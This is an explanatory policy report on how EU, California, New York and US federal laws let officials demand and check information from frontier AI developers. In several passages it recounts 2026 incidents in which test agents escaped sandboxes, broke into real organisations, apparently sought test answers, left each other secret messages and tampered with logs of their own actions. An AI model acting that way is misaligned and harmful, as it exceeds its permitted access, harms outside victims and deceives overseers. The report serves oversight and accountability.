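# Legal powers to demand information from AI developers and inspect their models

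## The difference between receiving a claim and checking it

Several governments now require companies that build the most capable AI models to report on those models to public officials. In the European Union, the AI Act of 2024 imposes this duty. The European Commission's AI Office supervises the Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. No other body can enforce those rules, according to *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026). California and New York have passed laws for what they call frontier developers, companies that train models using more than a set amount of computation. Congress has not passed a comparable law, so federal officials would have to rely on older statutes such as the Defense Production Act of 1950, whose section 705 lets the President gather information from companies.

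An official who receives a company's report learns what the company claims, but cannot tell from the report alone whether the claims are true. The company may have lied, or it may have reported four tests accurately and left out a fifth. It may also believe everything it reported and be wrong, and events in the summer of 2026 show that this is plausible.

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review that the AI company Anthropic began on 23 July of that year. The company went back over its own cybersecurity tests, in which its Claude models try to break into fictional companies on machines that are supposed to be sealed off. In 141,006 test runs, it found three incidents in which a model had reached the open internet and broken into a real organisation's systems. The earliest dated from April. Neither Anthropic nor the outside firm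 that worked on the tests with it had known that the machines were connected to the internet, and the two victims that Anthropic had reached had noticed nothing. If a government had asked Anthropic in June whether any model had got out of a test, the company would have honestly answered no, even though its own records contained evidence that this was false.

Selection is harder to spot, because everything in a selective account can be accurate. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent is a model that works through many steps on its own, using software tools such as a web browser.) OpenAI asked two independent research firms, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the attack. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI asked them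 to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July. The firms had about 1,300 transcripts of what agents did that week, and they wrote 91 pages. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, an internal team had seen models reaching the open internet in late May, and an alert in June did not stop the testing. The public knows about these earlier events because OpenAI disclosed them, and a reviewer who kept to the assigned week would probably not have come across them.

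So the useful question about any legal power is whether it gives officials evidence for or against a claim that the developer did not select or write. A power that gives them such evidence is a *checking power*. This test has little to do with trust, because even if METR and Redwood are completely independent, OpenAI still set the scope of their work.

### The kinds of power

Under a **filing duty**, a company must send or publish a report at set times, or after set events, without anyone asking. Because the company writes the whole report, a filing duty alone never gives anyone the power to check it. It does commit the company to a definite statement, which a document, a test or an employee can later contradict, and a company that expects contradiction will presumably draft more carefully. But that benefit depends on there being some other way for contradicting evidence to come out.

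An **information demand** is an official order or request, backed by a penalty, to hand over particular documents or answer particular questions. In the United States it is often a subpoena, which a court can enforce. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules.

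Whether a demand lets an official check a company's claim depends on its wording. "Describe how you keep agents contained" will produce another account written by the company, while "Send the network logs of this group of machines for July" will produce records that existed before anyone asked. Even then, the company runs the search, and the official has to know that the logs exist. According to a Euronews report cited in *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic had both voluntarily handed over papers about the summer's incidents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. In the first round of requests to providers of the most advanced models, the Office asked, among other things, whether the models run in environments they cannot break out of.

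In a **model evaluation**, officials or experts acting for them test the model itself. Because they choose the questions and see the answers, this is the clearest case of a power to check what a model can do. But an evaluation cannot show what a model did in the past, so a test in December would not reveal what an agent did in July.

An **entry power** lets officials go into a company's premises, examine records or equipment there and question staff. Its main advantage over a demand by letter is that officials do the searching instead of the company.

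A person giving **sworn testimony** answers questions under oath and commits a crime by knowingly answering falsely. The witness's memory and legal risk are separate from the company's, and the questioner can follow up on an evasive reply. But witnesses can report only what they know. If Anthropic's staff had testified in June, they could have sworn in good faith that no model had got out.

A regulator may also be able to order a company to act, for instance by withdrawing a model from sale. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) treats this as the last step of an escalating sequence in the EU, after document requests and evaluations. Officials use such an order once they think they know the answer, and it produces no evidence, though it matters a great deal to the company.

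### Three claims by an imaginary developer

Suppose a developer files these statements with a government:

1. "We trained the model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations."
2. "Our tests found that the model gives no serious help in making a biological weapon."
3. "No agent has left its test environment since July."

Each could be false, and each would need different evidence to refute it.

**The computation claim.** A model consists largely of numbers called *weights*. During training, computers process enormous amounts of text and other data and gradually adjust the weights so that the model's outputs fit the data better. *Training computation* is the total number of additions and multiplications this takes. Lawmakers like the figure because a company can estimate it before anyone knows what the model will be able to do. The Commission's guidelines count a model as general-purpose if it can generate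 language and its training took more than 10²³ of these operations, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. The imaginary model's training took 3,000 times that number.

There are two ways to work the number out. One starts from the design. For the usual kind of language model, a common approximation is

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

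where $C$ is the training computation, $N$ is the number of weights the model uses on each piece of text, and $D$ is the number of pieces (tokens, roughly word fragments) in the training data. A trillion weights and 50 trillion tokens give 3 × 10²⁶.

The other way starts from the machines. Take a chip that can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and assume, for illustration, that training keeps it 40% busy. Then

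$$\frac{3 \times 10^{26}}{0.4 \times 10^{15}} = 7.5 \times 10^{11} \text{ chip-seconds}$$

or about 208 million chip-hours. That is 100,000 chips running for 87 days. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour it comes to a bill of some $417 million. Spending on this scale leaves traces: invoices from a cloud company, electricity bills, and the logs in which a data centre's software records which job ran on which chips and when.

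The computing bills are useful evidence because another company writes them. But a developer also uses chips for experiments, failed runs and serving customers, so the total bill sets only an upper limit on the computation that went into one model. A claimed figure above that limit must be wrong. However, a developer near a legal threshold has more reason to understate the figure than to overstate it, and a large bill does not refute a low figure if the company can say that the rest went on experiments. An official needs the job logs to check that. Testing the model would not help, because its answers do not reveal how many operations went into it. The weights would help only partly, since an official could use them to work out the number of parameters, $N$, but not the amount of training data, $D$.

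The weapons claim is about what "our tests found", so the company's own test records could refute it, for example if two of ten tests came out badly. An official will also want to know whether the tests were any good, which requires running new ones.

The results of new tests depend on whether the model's *safeguards*, the measures that keep it from giving dangerous help, are on. Some safeguards are in the model itself, because the developer has trained it to refuse certain requests. Others are outside the model, and these are classifiers, which are separate programs that screen for misuse, and monitoring of how people use the model. If the model fails to help with its safeguards on, the tester cannot tell whether it lacks the knowledge or is refusing to share it. That test shows what an ordinary customer would get, while a test with safeguards off shows what someone could get after stealing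 the weights or finding a way around the protections. A developer could accurately report the result with safeguards on to a reader who mistakes it for the result with them off.

Anthropic runs capability tests without the safeguards of its public models to measure what the underlying model can do. A model described as tested "without safeguards" may still have some. In the tests that went wrong in 2026, the models lacked the usual classifiers and monitoring but kept their safety training. Anthropic also sometimes tests "helpful-only" versions, which lack that training. An official who reads that a company tested a model without safeguards should ask which ones were missing.

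How an official gets access to the model also matters. Most outsiders use an *API* (application programming interface), which lets their software send requests to a model on the developer's computers and receive the answers. The developer keeps the weights, can place filters between the user and the model, and can record every question, which would show it what a regulator is looking for. Someone who holds the weights can run the model independently and alter it, for example by training it not to refuse requests. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) therefore lists API access, source code, weights and hosting infrastructure as separate things to which officials may request access, and allows them to have the provider's logging of their work switched off.

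A single set of answers that a specialist judges seriously useful to a weapon-maker refutes the claim that a model gives no serious help, but even a hundred useless answers only make the claim more plausible. The developer and the official also need a standard for "serious", such as how much further a person gets with the model than with a search engine. Without one, they could agree about every answer and still disagree about the claim.

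**The escape claim.** A *test environment* is a set of machines on which a developer lets an agent act, with barriers meant to keep it from reaching anything else. The claim concerns past events, so the evidence has to be records and memories. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), a research paper on finding the causes of such incidents, identifies three kinds of information that investigators need: activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about the tools the agent uses. The logs matter most for this claim because documentation describes where the barriers were supposed to be. In Anthropic's tests, the written instructions stated that there was no internet access when there was, and only a record of the actual connections could show the error.

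The logs need to be raw, because whoever writes a summary at the company has already decided what counts as an escape. Raw logs can also mislead, even when the developer is honest. METR and Redwood told Forlini that the OpenAI agents had undertaken a large project to tamper with the logs of their own actions. Records that an agent cannot write to, such as those of a network operator, are better evidence.

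Staff testimony exposes a different kind of error. OpenAI did not find evidence that its agents were behind the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July, about a week after the attack peaked, but some of its staff had seen models getting onto the internet in May. If the company had denied this in June, questioning those staff could have exposed the denial as false. At Anthropic nobody knew, so only the logs could have exposed a false denial. Officials also cannot rely on victims to report a breach. Hugging Face disclosed its breach before OpenAI knew that it was responsible, but the organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing.

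### Which laws are in force

The AI Act's duties for model providers began in August 2025, but WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the Commission could start enforcing them. The regulation on how the Commission conducts evaluations followed on 10 August, according to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. California's frontier AI law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). New York's governor signed the final version of the state's own law in March, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives its starting date as 1 January 2027.

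The federal power has the least certain future. Most of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it, and section 705 is not among the four exceptions listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moves the expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026. It is part of a stopgap funding measure that became law in early September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. In April, a House committee voted 41–0 for a bill that would extend the Act to 2031, but the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) found no companion bill in the Senate as of August.

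| Law | In force on 5 December 2026? | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Yes | Duties since August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| EU Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 | Yes | Since 10 August 2026 |
| US Defense Production Act, section 705 | Yes | Expires 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it |
| California, Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) | Yes | Since 1 January 2026 |
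| New York, Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act | No | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |

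## Reports that developers must file without being asked

California, New York and the EU all require large AI developers to file reports. Illinois has enacted a similar law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The requirements differ a lot in how specific the reports must be and who can read them, and both differences affect the chance that someone will catch a false statement.

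### Who has to file

Both state laws first define the models they cover by the computation used to train them. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which begins at section 22757.10 of the state's Business and Professions Code, a *frontier model* is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts to train such a model. It becomes a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year, and most of the filing duties apply only to large frontier developers. California would require a frontier developer that had raised billions from investors but sold almost nothing to file a short report at each release and to report the most serious incidents.

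New York uses the same two thresholds. The EU's computation threshold is ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations (WilmerHale, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB-53)*, 2025). The AI Act presumes that a model above this threshold carries *systemic risk*, its term for large-scale risk from the most capable models. The model's provider (the company that develops it and puts it on the EU market) then has extra duties.

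The hypothetical developer in the previous section had 100,000 chips that together performed 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. Its 87-day training run would cross the EU threshold on the third day and the American one on the twenty-ninth.

In California, each developer works out for itself whether SB 53 covers it, and the law does not require it to register with anyone. The legislature seems to have seen that this could make coverage hard to check. Each year, starting by 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions, and one factor it must consider is whether outsiders could verify who is covered.

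### California's three routine filings

A large frontier developer must publish a *frontier AI framework* on its website and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten topics, including the thresholds at which it considers a model's capabilities dangerous, the measures it takes when a model exceeds them, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks of using its own models internally. The company must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

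The framework concerns *catastrophic risk*, defined narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

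Within those limits, the company decides what to promise. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of the near-final bill noted that it set no particular standards for the disclosures and only required developers to explain whether and how they manage these risks. It is therefore hard to show that a company has broken its promises if it promised very little.

The second filing is a *transparency report*, due when a company releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must give basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and state how far outside evaluators took part. The imaginary developer could repeat its claim about biological weapons almost word for word in such a summary and keep the test records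 to itself. A developer may also make redactions needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must then describe the redactions and keep the full version for five years, but that version helps an official only if another law allows the official to demand it.

Only a release to outsiders triggers that report. A third filing covers models that a company uses internally. Every three months, a large developer must send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of the catastrophic risk from internal use. The developer can choose another reasonable schedule by telling the Office in writing. Under this wording, a company that made no assessment during a quarter apparently has nothing to send, although its framework must still describe how it assesses such risks. According to the Office's *California Cybersecurity Integration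 Center* page, it receives these summaries, along with incident reports from developers and the public, through a confidential portal.

### New York's version

New York's law resembles California's because the governor insisted on changes. When Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, she objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Amendments she signed in March 2026 aligned it with California's SB 53. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, copies most of California's definitions and all three of its routine filing requirements.

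A few of the changes could matter in practice. A framework must describe "in detail" how the developer *handles* each topic, whereas a California framework must describe how the developer *approaches* it. That should make it harder to comply by writing only generalities. A developer that wants a different schedule for its internal-use summaries needs the regulator's agreement.

The regulator is a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Large frontier developers must keep a current disclosure statement on file there to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement names the company's owners, its addresses and three contact people, one of whom is responsible for receiving official inquiries. It includes no information about the safety of the company's models. The company renews the statement every two years and pays a share of the office's costs.

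The New York office can also make rules, so the state could demand more detailed filings without a new statute. The office may consider requiring further reports, including more information after an incident, and it may require companies to send it their frameworks. Under California's SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services can make rules only to accept federal incident-reporting standards in place of the state's.

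### What the EU receives

Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the systemic-risk condition or the provider learns that it will. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* explains that training on this scale takes a lot of planning, including allocating computing resources in advance. The two weeks can therefore start before training has finished. The notification must include the information that shows the condition has been met.

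The provider may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission decides. If a provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model as posing systemic risk once it learns of the model. A panel of scientific experts can alert the Commission to such models. The Commission also publishes a list of models with systemic risk.

The European Commission's *Article 53* covers technical documentation, including the training and testing process and the results of evaluations. Providers must write this documentation and keep it up to date, but they hand it over only on request, so this is not strictly a filing duty. It therefore already exists when an official asks for it. Providers must also publish a summary of the content they trained on.

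Article 55 applies only to models with systemic risk. Their providers must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay" (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 55*), but Article 55 sets no specific number of days.

Most of the detail comes from the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary code that providers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Providers that do not sign it must show compliance by other adequate means. A signatory adopts a safety framework at least two weeks before it puts a model on the market, and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. The framework must include an estimate of when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its existing models has reached. The company also sends the Office a *Model Report* by the time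 the model goes on the market, and may redact it only where national security laws require. The full report can be up to 15 business days late if the Office believes the company is acting in good faith and the company sends a shorter interim report. For its most capable models, the company normally updates the report at least every six months, and sooner if a serious incident or near miss materially undermines the reasoning in it.

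The Code requires far more substantive reports than either state law. The company must explain why it considers the model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would make that explanation untrue, which gives officials specific claims to check against later events. It must provide all evaluation results that bear on systemic risk. It must also compare the risks with safeguards in place to the risks when testers have drawn out everything the model can do, so it would be difficult to present results obtained with safeguards as a full account of the risks.

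Signatories also have to include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. This is raw evidence, although the company draws the sample. Five is not many. If a fraction $p$ of the answers in a test are dangerous, the chance that a random sample of $n$ answers contains at least one of them is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

Suppose 2% of a model's answers to questions about weapons are seriously useful, and the company has wrongly scored them as harmless. A sample of five answers would reveal the mistake about 10% of the time, and a sample of 150 about 95% of the time. The Office may ask for a larger sample, and would need to do so to detect rare failures.

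The public sees much less of this than the AI Office does. Signatories publish high-level summaries of their frameworks and model reports only when that is needed to reduce risks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. In California, developers must post both their frameworks and their release reports on public websites, and officials receive little more than the public does.

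| | California | New York (from 1 January 2027) | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁶ operations; most duties also need revenue above $500 million | Same | 10²⁵ operations |
| Recipients | The public; Office of Emergency Services for incidents and internal-use summaries | The public; Department of Financial Services office for incidents, internal-use summaries and disclosure statements | AI Office; national authorities for some incidents |
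| Safety framework | Published; changes within 30 days | Same | Sent within 5 business days (Code) |
| New model | Report by release | Same | Notification within 2 weeks; Model Report by market release (Code) |
| Internal use | Summary every 3 months, or on the developer's own reasonable schedule | Summary every 3 months, or on a schedule the office agrees to | No separate summary |
| Incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days by type (Code) |
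| What the public sees | Frameworks, release reports, yearly anonymised incident data from 2027 | Same, with incident data from 2028, and a list of developers | List of models, training-content summaries, some high-level summaries |

### The Hugging Face attack under each law

The attack of July 2026 is a good test of the incident rules because nobody disputes that it was serious. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models found an unknown flaw in their only route out, an internal service that fetched software packages. They moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access, then broke into Hugging Face with stolen credentials, apparently to look for the answers to the test. The campaign involved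 more than 17,000 automated actions. On 20 July, OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

In California, a developer has 15 days to report a *critical safety incident*, so a report would have been due on 4 August. The developer is the first to decide whether an event counts. Four kinds of event do: (1) someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights without authorisation, resulting in death or injury; (2) a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm; (3) the developer loses control of a model, resulting in death or injury; or (4) a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

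No deaths, injuries or damage close to $1 billion were reported, so deception is the only remaining ground for requiring a report. SB 53 excludes only deception that occurs in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking. KQED's report that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running is therefore probably too broad. According to Mission Local, the independent investigators found that agents had left each other secret messages and tampered with their logs, which looks like deception against the developer. It is less clear whether this also demonstrated a materially higher risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and the statute gives no method for deciding.

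Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". After the investigators published their findings later that month, a spokesperson for the Office still told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

If the attack had qualified, OpenAI would have had to send the Office a report giving the date, the reasons the event qualified, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. The Office must review such a report and may pass it to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. The report is exempt from public-records requests. The chapter does not give the Office power to ask follow-up questions, so a false statement in a report would stand unless someone else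 contradicted it. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation of the hack, but his powers to demand evidence come from other laws.

**New York.** The RAISE Act was not yet in force, and it defines a critical safety incident as California does, so the same argument about deception would arise. The deadline is much shorter, though, and the developer has less control over when it starts. The 72 hours begin when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough facts to support a reasonable belief that one has, so a company could not delay the deadline by putting off its own conclusion. If the evidence of 20 July had been enough, the report would have been due on 23 July. The office could forward the report to other agencies and would have to consider sending it to the Attorney General. It could also require more information after an incident, if it had already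 made a rule allowing this.

**In the EU**, the attack was probably reportable. The Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach that their model led to, and it lists cyberattacks as an example. This applies even if nobody was injured and the signatory only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model was responsible. Counting from 20 July, the deadline would have been 25 July. (The other deadlines are two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for violations of fundamental rights. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes the two-day and 15-day deadlines.) One of the models was unreleased, but signatories accept duties over a model's entire lifecycle, including development before release.

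In the EU, too, the provider is the first to decide whether it must report a serious incident. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* observes that the Code leaves the reporting criteria open, which gives companies some leeway.

A European report would have had to include many more details that could turn out to be wrong. The first version covers the dates, the harm and the victim, the chain of events, the model, the available material on the model's role, the company's response, and what it recommends that the authorities do. The company then sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The company must also analyse the root cause, including the model's inputs and any safeguards that failed. The updates matter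 because an account OpenAI wrote on the fifth day might well have relied on logs its agents had falsified.

There appears to be no public information on whether OpenAI sent such a report. The AI Office could respond to one by formally requesting documents or evaluating the model, though in July it would have had to wait until 2 August for its enforcement powers to start.

All of these deadlines depend on the developer noticing an incident. Anthropic discovered its April incident only when it reviewed its tests months later, so even a 72-hour deadline would have made no difference. The EU's Code partly addresses this problem by having signatories monitor media reports, social media and incident databases, but this monitoring cannot reveal a breach that the victim has not noticed either.

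### How the states dropped mandatory audits

In 2024, California's legislature passed a stronger check, SB 1047, which would have required AI developers to undergo independent audits, according to CSET's *California’s Approach to AI Governance*. The audits would have been annual, and companies would also have had to maintain a kill switch. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, arguing in his veto message that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security".

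*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) then proposed a "trust but verify" approach, which SB 53 took up. The state's Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of technology trade groups still opposed an earlier draft unless the legislature amended it, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. That draft would have covered companies with revenues above $100 million. The final Act raised the threshold to $500 million and does not require audits. Amendments of 5 September 2025 turned the bill into the present Act, according to the California Senate's analysis, and Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that industry lobbying had weakened it. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told KQED that he had worked hard with Governor Newsom on a version the governor would sign.

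The RAISE Act as amended has none either. New York also dropped a simpler check from the Act's original version, which let the Attorney General see a company's unredacted safety protocol, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final version instead has the company keep the unredacted text for five years. Both states require a large developer to describe its use of outside assessors and state how far they were involved in a release, but it seems a developer can lawfully answer that they were not involved at all.

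Supporters of audits say that without them, nobody regularly checks the filings. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) similarly concludes that SB 53 gets companies to disclose their intentions, when what matters is verified compliance. The summer's events strengthened this case. METR and Redwood could investigate the Hugging Face attack only because OpenAI let them, and they agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well it had investigated and fixed the failures. If audits were legally required, the company would at least no longer decide whether to admit outsiders.

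*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), however, warns that AI changes so fast that an early rule can entrench a policy that does not work. It also says that California needs to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem, which suggests that an audit duty might have required more audits than qualified people could carry out. Hochul's complaint about specificity also applies to audits, since an auditor needs a standard to audit against and the companies write their own. Newsom's worry about false security concerned which models the bill covered, but it also applies to audits, because a clean audit reassures people even if the auditor checked the wrong things. Representatives Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren told Mission Local that they did not regret opposing SB 1047, and Khanna added that regulation belongs at the federal level.

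Audits would probably not have caught Anthropic's incidents in 2026 unless the auditor had gone through the connection records. The outside firm working on the tests had missed them too. Audits are much better suited to the simpler task of checking whether a company does what its published framework promises.

SB 53, as California enacted it, requires developers to report, protects employees who speak up, and sets penalties, but it includes no power to test a model, inspect records or send in an auditor. The text therefore does not support Ziosi and colleagues' description of SB 53's approach as one that empowers government bodies to verify what companies say. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state to strengthen it after the attack, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

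### The filings of 2026

Little published evidence exists so far on the quality of the filings. Incident reports and internal-use summaries are confidential, and California's first annual report on incidents is not due until 2027. At the hearing on 10 August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

The most specific allegation comes from the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, which claims that OpenAI broke the law at least three times in 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). In May, OpenAI published a framework in which it promised to assess each new model and place it in one of three tiers for each of four risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI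 then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, but the accompanying reports do not mention the tiers.

OpenAI told Forlini it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework, an older internal policy, and had given Astra that policy's highest rating for cyber risk. It said the newer document explains how its practices align with particular regulations. But according to the Midas Project, the older policy has no assessment for loss of control, the risk that OpenAI's agents had just demonstrated.

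The Midas Project found this without any legal powers, by comparing OpenAI's public promise with its public reports. It could not have done so in the EU if the documents had gone only to the AI Office. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers but failed to publish them, or it may have failed to follow its own framework by never carrying out the assessments. Only its internal records would show which happened.

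## US federal surveys under the Defense Production Act

The federal government demanded reports from AI developers two years before California did. It used the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in September 1950 to meet the industrial demands of the Korean War. Later presidents have used the act for purposes ranging from missile production to deliveries of baby formula, according to the Congressional Research Service. Under its best-known powers, the government can make companies fill its orders first or can pay them to expand production. Section 705 supports those powers by letting the President find out what companies have and can do.

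### The order of 2023 and the survey of 2024

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe development and use of AI. Section 4.2 gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports under the Defense Production Act. Companies that were developing a *dual-use foundation model*, or had shown that they intended to, would have to report their training activities and plans, how they protected the training process and the weights, and how the model had done in *red-team* tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster would have to report its location and computing power.

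"Dual-use" refers to technology with both civilian and military uses. Under the definition in Commerce's later notice of a proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024), a dual-use model is broadly trained, has at least tens of billions of parameters, and either performs very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or could easily be modified to do so. These tasks include helping non-experts make biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. Safeguards do not exempt a model from the definition, so a company could not avoid reporting by training its model to refuse dangerous requests.

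Nobody can be sure whether a model fits that description before training it, so the order also set numerical thresholds for Commerce to use until it wrote its own. A model counted if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations, the figure that California and New York later adopted. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. A cluster counted if its machines were in one data centre, exchanged data at more than 100 gigabits a second and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second. The imaginary developer's 100,000 chips, at 10¹⁵ operations a second each, would have just met that last threshold.

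Commerce gave the job to its Bureau of Industry and Security, which is better known for controlling exports. The Bureau also surveys American industries on behalf of the armed forces and other agencies, usually asking about employment, finances, supply chains and research. *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (Bullock, 2024) describes most of these surveys as one-off studies that end in a long assessment of the industry. The Bureau had already carried out one on AI in 1994.

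On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, the Bureau sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop dual-use foundation models. The answers are confidential, so the public cannot compare them with the companies' public statements. The Bureau could survey only companies it knew about, so it might have missed developers that had not publicized their work.

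### The rule that Commerce proposed

In September 2024 the Bureau proposed to replace the single survey with permanent reporting and to require companies to identify themselves. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, all of them well-resourced technology firms.

On the 15th of January, April, July and October, a company would have emailed the Bureau about any training run above 10²⁶ operations, or any large cluster, that it planned for the next six months. It would then have had 30 days to answer all of the Bureau's questions, and seven days to respond to any request for clarification unless it asked for more time. If an answer was incomplete, the company would have had 14 days to submit a fuller one, and the Bureau could have kept sending it back.

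A company with nothing more to report would have had to confirm this each quarter for seven quarters before it could stop filing. Those confirmations would have been useful because, unlike silence, they were statements that someone could later disprove.

Suppose the imaginary developer planned to start its 87-day run on 1 September. It would have had to announce the run by 15 April, because the notice due that day covered everything planned until 15 October. If the Bureau sent its questions on 1 May, the answers would have been due on 31 May. A clarifying question sent on 10 June would have needed a reply by 17 June, about 11 weeks before training began. None of the state or European filings described above would reliably give officials that much warning.

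The company's answers would have covered its training activities, its physical and digital security, who owned and held the weights, the results of its red-team tests and the measures it took in response. In June the developer could have described only plans and protections, and it would have reported the test results in a later quarter. The Bureau's notice specifies tests of whether the model makes biological weapons easier to develop, finds and exploits software flaws, can use software to influence real or virtual events, or can copy or spread itself. So the Bureau could have asked about all three of the imaginary developer's claims.

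These topics were a minimum, since the Bureau's questions "may not be limited to" them. One of the topics was also a catch-all for other information about safety, reliability or risks to national security. Bullock considered this flexibility a main strength of the proposal because the Bureau could change its questions as the technology changed.

The work involved was modest. The Bureau expected it to take companies a total of 5,000 hours a year. Split among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or two working weeks per quarter for one employee.

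Some of the details would have affected who had to report:

- The Bureau counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. A company that counted the pair as one would have reported a run of 1.8 × 10²⁶ as 0.9 × 10²⁶, just under the threshold.
- The threshold applied to a "training run", while California's law adds up everything that goes into a model, including later fine-tuning. The Bureau defined a run broadly, as any process by which a model learns from data. Even so, a company might have argued that its main training and its later reinforcement learning were two runs, each below 10²⁶.
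- For clusters, the Bureau raised the networking speed to 300 gigabits a second and dropped the condition that the machines stand in one data centre. It also required *more* than 10²⁰ operations a second, so the imaginary developer would have needed one more chip.
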